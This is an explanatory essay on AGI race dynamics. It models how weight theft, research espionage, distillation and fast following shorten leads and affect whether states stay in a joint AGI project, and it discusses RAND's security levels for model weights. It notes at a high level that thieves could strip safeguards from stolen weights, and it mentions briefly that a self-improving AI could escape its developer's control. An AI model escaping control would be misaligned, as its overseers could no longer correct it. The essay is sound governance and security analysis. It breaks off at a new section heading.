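# Espionage, weight theft and fast following as limits on what a state could win by building AGI alone

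## The choice between a joint AGI project and a solo program

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. There is no agreed definition. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) each use their own, but most describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range of fields, with some autonomy. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which AGI must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who now do it, experts included. The exact definition matters little for the question of who builds AGI and who copies it, because states could race toward any AI strong enough to let its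 owner dominate the others, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out.

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training as thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data. Once training ends, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Compute refers to these chips, the data centers that house them and the power that feeds them. A developer needs compute both to train a model and to run it. Compute is much harder to copy than a file, and it is very unevenly spread. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

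### Joint projects and solo programs

Here, a joint project is an AGI program that several states fund, run and benefit from together. A solo program is one that a single state runs outside any joint project, through its own laboratories or companies.

Proposals for a joint AGI project have usually borrowed from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or from CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for Intelsat instead, the organization that states set up in the 1960s to own a global satellite communications network, on the grounds that the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial. Forethought's 2026 note turns this model into a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry can't do without,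 such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban all training of frontier models (the most capable of their time) outside the project. Countries that stayed out but agreed to stop such training would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, partly to give them less reason to steal the weights.

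Much of the draft addresses the danger that one member, the United States, would take the result for itself. Half the data centers would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding state could shut the data centers down. If the technique proves feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The other eight could therefore decrypt the weights without the United States, which could not do so alone. If the United States left, the others could still run the model, provided they had the chips.

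The temptation to leave a joint project and build AGI alone is mostly a problem when the United States or China is a member. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities by itself. Canada or the Netherlands could leave a joint project, but neither could then expect to reach AGI first.

These arguments are about proposals, since no group of states has announced a joint AGI project as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven European states and the European Commission launched on December 2. It will pool public computing power and private money. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) gives its starting funds as more than €1 billion and says that the participating countries plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year for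 five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI differs from the proposed joint projects in scale and openness. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that an allied project to build a frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion, several hundred times EFAI's starting funds. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on the same subject, Leicht calls the debate about sovereign frontier AI unserious. EFAI's founders have also committed it to open science. To the extent that a laboratory publishes its findings, a departing member has no secrets to take, so there is little risk of a member leaving to keep AGI for itself.

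Governments' other initiatives this year concern rules for AI rather than joint development. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). At a lunch with G7 leaders in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome.

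### Why a member might leave

A member of a joint project would share in much of what AGI might bring, such as faster growth and new medical treatments, so leaving makes sense only if a solo program offers something more. The main attraction of a solo program is the exclusive prize, meaning what the first to build AGI gains only because its rivals do not yet have it. For example, a weapon that defeats every existing defense is worth far more to a state that alone has it, while a cure for a disease is worth about as much to a country if its neighbor has it too.

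Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the most dramatic version of this prize in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. The most extreme outcome would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A smaller exclusive prize might also tempt a government, such as a few years of superiority in cyber operations or of selling products that nobody else can make.

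The other motive is fear that another member will leave first, which may lead a government to leave even if it would be content to share AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the prisoner's dilemma that people who favor a race see between two states. Each state does best if it races while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back while the other races. Racing is therefore better whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Aschenbrenner cites the same two motives when he dismisses arms control for superintelligence as extremely unstable, because the incentive to break out and the fear that others will do so are both too great.

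The strength of these motives depends on how far ahead the first state to leave would get. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements that rival states would enforce through restrictions built into their AI chips. It considers the danger that a state might secretly work out how to get around the restrictions before breaking the agreement. Its unprepared rival would take longer to unlock its own chips, giving the defector more time to build a lead. Anything that shortens that lead should make such agreements more stable.

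### Four ways to copy a leader

In this section, the leader is the program that is ahead, and a follower is any program trying to catch up. The imitation lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. A follower can shorten the lag by four routes, each taking a different thing from the leader.

| Route | What the follower takes | What the follower must still supply |
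|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The model: a copy of the finished weights | Chips to run it, and the skill to use and improve it |
| Espionage on research | The knowledge: unpublished methods for training and running models | Chips, data and staff for a training run of its own |
| Distillation | The answers: the leader's outputs, as training material for another model | A reasonably strong model to train, and access to the leader's |
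| Fast following | The idea: that the thing can be done, and roughly how | Nearly everything else |

The routes also call for different defenses. A leader that secures its weights perfectly may still lose its research secrets when an employee changes jobs or a spy reads internal messages. If it protects both but sells access to its model, customers can collect the model's answers and use them to train their own. It could prevent this distillation by keeping the model entirely to itself, but it would lose most of the commercial income. Fast following is the hardest route to close, because any visible use of AGI shows rivals that AGI is possible.

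Aschenbrenner distinguishes stealing algorithms from stealing weights by how much compute the thief would still need. If China stole only the algorithms, it would have to match American training clusters, which he thought it could do by building power plants and data centers faster. If it stole the weights of an AI that can do AI research, it could skip the training and start improving the stolen system at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a leader may also lose a substantial part of its lead through distillation, which requires no break-in.

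### The argument from short leads

Put together, the temptation to leave and the ease of copying give an argument that joint projects might hold together better than the prisoner's dilemma suggests:

1. The exclusive prize is a main reason for a member to leave a joint project.
2. Theft, espionage, distillation and fast following keep the imitation lag short.
3. A short imitation lag leaves the leader little of the exclusive prize.
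4. A smaller exclusive prize makes leaving less attractive.

Conclusion: short imitation lags favor staying in the joint project.

A member of a joint project has less reason to leave when the lag before rivals catch up is short than when it is long, but leaving may still be the better choice. That depends on how the member's outside option, the best it can expect if it leaves, compares with what it gets by staying. The exclusive prize is one part of the outside option, and its size can be calculated for different lags.

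Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument, but about racing in general rather than leaving a joint project. They argue that an actor probably needs a large lead to dominate others, and that theft and distillation make large leads hard to keep. They therefore rate the payoff of racing alone as no better than that of mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the automatic choice. They call none of these considerations conclusive, but they add that a state that fears being left behind may sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centers.

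Short lags should reduce the fear of being left behind as well as the temptation to leave. A member that can catch up within months loses less if another leaves first, so it has less reason to leave early as a precaution. But this works only if governments believe the lags will be short. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever it can really do. A government that wrongly expects to keep AGI to itself for five years will be as tempted to leave as if it really could.

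The first premise is also weaker than it may look, because a state might leave the joint project for reasons that the prospect of being copied would not weaken. Forethought's note lists bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project and warns that it could make the project fall behind competitors. A member that leaves because the project is slow, or because it is often outvoted, may not care much how soon others copy its work.

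The second premise describes a situation that a leader can try to change. In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, but he concluded that the United States should lock the laboratories down and keep its lead. A member thinking of leaving the joint project could reason in the same way. Its decision depends on the lag it expects after it has tightened security, stopped selling access and restricted what its researchers may say, and that lag could be a good deal longer than the one the industry has now.

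Two objections would most weaken the case for a joint project, even if every route of copying stays open. First, a short lead may be enough. If the leader can turn a few months of having AGI alone into a lasting advantage, as Situational Awareness considers plausible, it still gains most of the benefit even if rivals soon catch up. Second, copying may reward states that stay outside the joint project, since a state that can steal or imitate the project's results has less reason to join, pay and accept its rules.

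## How the length of a lead changes the gain from leaving

Game theorists analyze choices like this by giving each side a number, its payoff, for every possible outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do so for two states that can either race to AGI or hold back. They begin with payoffs that would justify racing. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is the dominant strategy, meaning that it gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races.

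Each of their arguments against racing then changes one of the numbers:

| Argument | Both hold back | Lone racer | State left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race makes catastrophes likelier | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A lone racer may fail to dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The cut from 4 to 3 reflects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that a lone racer could keep a large enough lead. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. AI that rapidly improves itself might open the larger gap. But they argue that such rapid self-improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

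After this cut, racing is no longer strictly dominant, because if the other state holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. But racing never yields less than holding back, and it yields more if the other state races (1 instead of 0), so a cautious government would still race. Holding back becomes the better reply to restraint only in the last row, where mutual restraint yields 5.

They also warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the table can't show how short a lead would have to be to change a government's mind. The state left behind gets 0 in every row, as if its rival's lead lasted forever. Theft and distillation would shorten that lead, which should help the state left behind as well as hurt its rival.

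### Payoffs that depend on the lag

The following illustration lets both payoffs vary with the lead. Let k be the surviving share, the fraction of the exclusive prize that the leader still collects although rivals eventually catch up. It runs from 0, when copying is instant, to 1, when nobody ever catches up. Two members of a joint project each choose whether to stay or leave. The table gives the payoff to the member that chooses between the rows:

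| | The other member stays | The other member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | 2 − 2k |
| Leave | 2 + 2k | 2 |

When k is 1, the payoffs match those in the case for racing, with 4 for the state that leaves alone and 0 for the one left behind. When k is 0, the other member immediately has everything the leaver gains, so both get 2, as if both had left. For values in between, the other member loses whatever the leaver gains by being first.

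If the other member stays, the payoff is 3 for staying and 2 + 2k for leaving, so staying is better only when k is below 1/2. If the other member leaves, staying yields 2 − 2k and leaving yields 2, so leaving is better for any k above 0. Short lags can therefore remove the reason to leave when the other member stays, but not when it leaves.

A government rarely knows what its partner will do. Suppose it thinks the partner will stay with probability p. The expected value of staying is then 3p + (1 − p)(2 − 2k), and the expected value of leaving is p(2 + 2k) + 2(1 − p). The first exceeds the second by p − 2k, so staying is better when p is greater than 2k. If the government thinks its partner is equally likely to stay or leave, staying is better only when k is below 1/4.

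When k is between 0 and 1/2, the members are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare goes hungry. The two stable outcomes are that both hunt the stag or both hunt hares. Similarly, two members could stay in a joint project indefinitely if they trusted each other, or both leave if they did not.

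In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that trust matters in a similar way between two companies. Each company in their model profits from better technology, but pushing it further may cause a disaster that ends profits for both. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops too. They then let each company suspect that its rival may be one that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and each course is stable once both expect it. An endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely only when trust is high.

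The thresholds also depend on how much the joint project is worth to its members. If staying together were worth 5 to each member instead of 3, as in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a member that left a loyal partner would be worse off even with a permanent lead, because it would get at most 4. If bureaucracy reduced the value to 2.5, staying would be better only if k were below 1/4, even when the other member was certain to stay. If the project were worth no more than 2, members would have no reason to stay, however quickly rivals could copy a leaver.

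### From months to surviving share

The surviving share depends on two lengths of time. One is the imitation lag, L. The other is the conversion time, τ, which a leader needs to turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. A simple formula that links them is

k = 1 − e^(−L/τ)

where e is about 2.718. One way to read it is to suppose that the leader has the same chance of securing a lasting advantage in each month that it is ahead, and that doing so takes τ months on average. Then k is the probability that it succeeds before a follower catches up. If the lag equals the conversion time, k is about 0.63.

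| Conversion time (τ) | Imitation lag (L) | Surviving share (k) | Better reply to a partner that stays | Confidence needed that the partner will stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 0.22 | Stay | 44% |
| 12 months | 7 months | 0.44 | Stay | 88% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 0.86 | Leave | No level is enough |
| 3 months | 7 months | 0.90 | Leave | No level is enough |

When the conversion time is 12 months, a state gains by leaving a loyal partner if the lag exceeds about 8.3 months, and by leaving a partner as likely to leave as to stay if the lag exceeds about 3.5 months. When the conversion time is only three months, these thresholds fall to about two months and less than one month, respectively.

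A seven-month lag can therefore support either conclusion. The leader gets less than half of the exclusive prize if turning the lead into lasting dominance takes a year, and nearly all of it if that takes three months. Evidence about how fast rivals catch up isn't enough to decide between them. No state has yet turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so estimates of the conversion time τ rest on judgment.

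Under the formula, even a very short lead has some value. With a conversion time of a year, a one-month lead is worth 8% of the exclusive prize. If dominance requires a wide gap, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may, a lead of a month or two might be worth nothing, and short lags would discourage leaving more than the formula implies. However, some advantages, such as secret access to a rival's military networks, might come early and last. A leader that gained them in its first weeks would keep more than the formula predicts.

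### Fear as well as greed

The illustration also quantifies the two motives for leaving, which are greed for the exclusive prize and fear of being left behind. When the surviving share is 0.22, the member left behind gets 1.56 instead of 0.

Short lags favor staying in large part because they also reduce the loser's loss. If they reduced only the winner's gain, the state left behind would still get 0. Staying with a partner that was as likely to leave as to stay would then yield 1.5 on average, while leaving would yield at least 2, however short the lag. With a surviving share of 0.22, a member would then need to be about 78% sure that its partner would stay before staying became the better choice. When the loser can catch up too, 44% is enough.

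Only a member's own ability to catch up protects it from being left behind. If China could steal a leaver's model within weeks but the remaining members needed two years to match it, the leaver would gain less, but the remaining members would fear being left behind almost as much as before. They would probably catch up faster than this, since they would have worked on the same system until the split. Under Forethought's draft treaty they would also keep the shared model, although a leaver such as the United States might take most of the chips needed to improve it.

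### Why better security can encourage a race

If a short lag makes leaving less attractive, anything that lengthens the lag, such as strong protection for weights, makes leaving more attractive. Rivals who can easily steal the winner's model soon catch up. If protection prevents this, a state gains more by winning and suffers more by losing, so it has stronger reasons to race, out of both greed and fear.

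In the illustration, suppose that the conversion time is 12 months and better security raises the lag from 3 months to 24. The payoff for leaving alone rises from 2.44 to 3.73, and the payoff for being left behind falls from 1.56 to 0.27. This moves the two members from a stag hunt back to a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither has become more hostile or ambitious.

Secrecy has a related effect in a second model of two companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has each company choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge grows at a steady pace. If AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Mutual restraint is possible partly because each can respond when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. The longer this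 time, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. This kind of secrecy hides the fact that a company is speeding up. A state can protect its weights while letting inspectors see how much compute it is using, so tight security need not hide a race.

A joint project still has reasons to protect its weights. Thieves may be less careful with a dangerous model than its makers, and some may want it for attacks. Theft by outsiders also lowers the value of staying in the project, which gives members another reason to leave. A member would be less tempted to leave if it expected that it couldn't keep AGI to itself afterward. A project could try to protect its weights from outsiders while ensuring that no single member could lock the others out.

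### If every laboratory published everything

The lag would be zero if a leader published everything at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled what would then happen among competing AI laboratories. In the baseline model, three laboratories with the same amount of compute each choose how much of it to use to make AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the business of all three, and going slower leaves time for more safety research before AI becomes more dangerous.

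The laboratories go faster than would be best for them as a group for two reasons. They are competing for a prize, and a head start lowers the others' chances of winning it. Each laboratory also ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to its rivals. Gan compares these two forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk before a laboratory will accept it. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3%, of which the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

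Publishing every capability finding immediately removes both forces. All the laboratories work from the same frontier and arrive together, so none can win the prize by going faster. Each laboratory's research also speeds up progress and adds danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each laboratory weighs the two as the group would. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set. In Gan's baseline, the path from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

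The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the effect is illustrative. The slowdown also depends on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If it did not, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Real copying takes time, and Gan notes that even a delayed release gives the publishing laboratory a head start, which restores part of the contest. Gan also models a situation closer to this case, in which a head start affects the odds of winning half as much and the laboratories still keep their findings private. They then take about 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. Reducing the value of a lead slows the race in the model, but much less than full publication does.

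Gan also assumes that the gain from a head start grows more gradually than in the formula for k. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a seven-month head start would raise the leader's chance of winning against one rival from 50% to about 63%. In the payoff table above, that is a surviving share of about 0.26, well below the 0.44 that the formula gives for a conversion time of 12 months. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce an assumed amount of racing, so these figures are not evidence of how much a lead is really worth.

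Theft is also a poor substitute for publication because it does not give laboratories the reassurance of knowing that they are level. When every laboratory publishes, each knows what the others know. A thief learns the leader's findings but keeps its own findings secret, so the leader may not know that it has lost its lead, or may fear that the thief has moved ahead.

### If the winner had to share

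*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states that can each deploy AGI at a cost I. The game ends when one does. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the first state to deploy gets a share 1 − S of its value while the other gets S. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin.

The ruin is equally bad for both states whoever causes it, so its size has no effect on whether a state would rather go first or second. Tan finds that a state prefers to go first once the value of AGI exceeds

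I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and the threshold is I/π. At this value a state may deploy even though the expected loss from ruin makes deployment a bad choice for the state itself. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region. If the second state gets a quarter of the value, the threshold doubles. With an equal split, no value is high enough to make going first attractive, and a state deploys only if it judges the benefits worth the danger.

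Tan suggests that a treaty could include a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share part of its gains. Copying could have a similar effect. In the payoff table above, the two members divide a total of 4 when one leaves, and the leaver's fraction is (1 + k)/2. If the same split applied in Tan's model, 1 − 2S would equal k and the threshold would become I/(kπ). It would be about 4.5 times its winner-takes-all level at a surviving share of 0.22, but only about 16% above that level at 0.86.

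Unlike a treaty with a windfall clause, copying does not depend on the winner keeping a promise after it becomes strong enough to break it. But copying would have to be very fast to prevent every premature deployment. Suppose the expected loss from ruin to each state is five times the cost of deployment. By Tan's formula, the second state would have to get about 45% of the prize for the first to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together. This corresponds to a surviving share of 0.09, or a lag of just over a month if conversion takes a year.

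Tan's game also ends with the first deployment. In reality, a state that copied the leader's AGI would probably deploy it too, perhaps with weaker safeguards, which would create a second chance of disaster. Sharing the benefits of one system would avoid this.

An earlier RAND analysis, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, may better fit a government that is still deciding whether to leave, because it covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan studies states that are already racing. According to Tan's summary, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Short lags would support restraint in their setting by reducing that advantage. Once one member had left and begun its own program, Tan's more pessimistic setting would be the closer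 match.

### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh write in both papers that their models may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their general lesson, that a rival has less reason to hurry when it gains less by being first, does apply to states. The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over, because states compete for different things and have unequal means.

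A company that comes second can still sell its products, and customers may switch to it later. A state may care most about power over its rivals, which it can gain only if someone else loses it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates this strategic control from the commercial prize in a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. Their shares of control add up to one. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances alone gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6, so without monitoring they face a prisoner's dilemma. Gan says no evidence guides the value placed on control.

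These payoffs can be used to check the claim that short lags never make staying dominant. Suppose that a country advancing alone takes only a fraction k of the control that the other would have had. Advancing alone then yields 1.6 + 1.6k, and pausing while the other advances yields 2.2 − 1.6k. When k is below about 0.56, pausing yields more whatever the other country does. In Gan's example, a second racer has to pay for its own program and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%, so a country that can soon copy the leader does better to wait.

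Staying could therefore be the dominant strategy if a second solo program would add a lot of danger and copying were fast and cheap. The case for staying is weaker in a joint project than in a pause, because the remaining members would keep paying for AGI development and adding to the risk.

Unequal compute also limits how much publication could help one state catch up with another. Gan's laboratories all have the same amount of compute, so they can all use a published finding equally well. In the model of two countries, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though this figure follows from the model's assumptions and was not measured. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch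 a leader that has stopped. If the leader keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower could on its own, the follower can narrow the lead by copying but never close it.

States also have no government above them that could make publication or a common pace compulsory, so they have to monitor each other. Fast catching up can make this harder. In Gan's model, the faster a country can catch up, the less time the other has to respond if that country secretly resumes development during a pause. Giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

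An agreement is harder to keep when a country can break it and quickly overtake a partner that is still holding back, but easier to keep when the partner can quickly catch up. Gan calculates that an agreement between two equally capable countries can hold only if a country that broke it would need a lead of at least about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. This case is the closest to a joint project, whose members would start from the same system when one of them left.

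## Stealing model weights and research secrets

A follower could cut its lag to almost nothing by stealing the weights of the leader's finished model. It could also steal unpublished research and use it to train its own model. The thief can use stolen weights immediately but learns little from them about how to build the next model. Stolen research takes longer to become useful because the thief still has to train a model with it, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward.

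### A model is a file

Because a trained model is a file, a stolen copy works as well as the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. The thief only needs chips to run the model, whereas stealing the plans for a fighter jet still leaves the jet to be built.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

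The weights of a frontier model can fill terabytes, which gives a company a better chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. But chips need the weights to answer every question, so a company that sells access to its model has to keep working copies in data centers that customers can reach over the internet.

### How secure the leading laboratories are

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

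| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups that are not trying very hard |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
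| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, when they make one target a priority |

RAND compiled 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, in nine categories, from the literature and interviews with about 30 experts. Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so the defender has to cover all of them. In 2024 RAND considered level 5, its highest security level, not yet possible to reach, and thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

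The two leading American companies still seem to be near the middle of this scale. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through several previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic therefore disputes the assessment, but not that a highly capable state might succeed.

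Progress also seems slow. Thiergart (2025), writing in *Security* in May, estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing level 2 and solidly reaching level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. This estimate and the newspaper's are both informal, so they can't show exactly how much has changed.

Lisa Thiergart co-founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data center companies. It wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of the requirements. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and more secure chips. The requirements are meant to protect against an attacker comparable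 to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Level 5 may come too late for the first models that automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before any laboratory reaches level 5. A state that left a joint project in the next year or two would therefore have to assume that a determined rival could steal its model.

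### What the thief still lacks

Whoever steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities without the restrictions its developer imposes on users, and can retrain the model to remove safeguards built into the weights. But a state that wants to catch up also needs chips, the methods behind the model, and a way to build the next one.

The number of copies a thief can run depends on how many chips it has. Suppose the leader has enough chips to run a million copies of its AGI, and the thief has a fifth as much compute. The thief could then run about 200,000 copies, each as capable as one of the leader's, but together they would do only a fifth of the work. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that China has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States, so China would be in roughly this position if it stole a model from an American program that used all of America's AI chips.

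The thief may do better than this in the field it cares about most. If the leader uses half its compute to serve customers and the thief uses none, the thief can run two fifths as many copies on military research as the leader. The thief may do worse if its chips are poorly suited to the stolen model.

Having fewer copies of a model matters more for some tasks than for others. Two hundred thousand copies may be enough to find the weak points in a rival's military network, but they can't replace as many office workers as a million can. Theft should therefore reduce an advantage that depends on the model's quality more than one that depends on the amount of work its copies can do.

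The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained them. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would learn the architecture but not much else. If the company had trained the model on its internal documents, though, the thief might extract research secrets by questioning it. Banerjee also suspects that an attacker who could reach the weights would probably have stolen many of the research secrets already.

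*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. That may be true on the day of the theft, but the thief may not stay level for long, because the leader will go on to train a better model. Banerjee sees little commercial value in stealing a model already on sale, since the thief would probably lack the chips to undercut the developer. If freely available models are only a couple of months behind, even a good copy soon loses most of its value.

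### Models that speed up AI research

A stolen model is far more valuable if it can help the thief build the next one. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's AI research five times faster. If a state stole it and got the same speedup, laboratories whose methods were ten months behind could make up the difference in about two months, rather than the ten they would need with a model that was no help in research.

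Aschenbrenner drew the same distinction in Situational Awareness. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would do little for China. He worried most about the theft of an AI that could do AI research by itself, just before it started to improve rapidly. He expected such a theft to erase the American lead, even if China had been far behind.

Whether the lead would stay closed depends partly on compute, because automated researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. Suppose that a model can build its successor in four months with the leader's compute, and that the successor needs another four months to build the model after that. A thief steals the first model on the day the leader finishes it, and has a fifth of the leader's compute. The table shows when each side would have the later models:

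| | Leader | Thief, if research speed is proportional to compute | Thief, if research speed rises with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Month 4 | Month 20 | Month 9 |
| Third model | Month 8 | Month 40 | Month 18 |

The thief starts level but falls behind again. If research speed is proportional to compute, the thief is 16 months late with the second model. If extra chips bring diminishing returns, as in the last column, it is about five months late with the second model and ten with the third.

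With a conversion time of 12 months, the formula from the previous section gives surviving shares of 0.74 for a lag of 16 months, 0.34 for five months and 0.57 for ten. A member with a loyal partner does better by leaving when the share is above 0.5. In this example, one theft would therefore remove the incentive to leave for at most one generation of models.

Continuing access would damage the leader much more than a single theft. A thief with a permanent way into the leader's network, or a well-placed spy, could take each new model soon after the leader finished it. If the thief stayed only a month behind, the leader would keep only about 8% of the exclusive prize. Having too few chips to build the next model would also matter less, because the thief could steal that model too, though it would still run fewer copies than the leader.

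It is unclear whether a state should expect one theft or several. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance, because the leader would tighten its security after discovering the theft, but he would not be surprised if there were many. A thief that expects only one chance has a reason to wait until the leader has a model that can do AI research.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model early in 2027. The model already speeds up the company's research, so the copy speeds up China's as well. The company responds by tightening security. It stays ahead, helped by its larger supply of chips, but its lead is so small that it is afraid to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the scenario as predicting a race between the United States and China without endorsing one.

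These events are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how likely such a theft is, but they illustrate how theft could affect a government differently before and after it leaves a joint project. A government that expects its model to be stolen has less to gain by leaving. If it has already left when the model is stolen, it may go faster and take more risks to rebuild its lead.

### Research secrets

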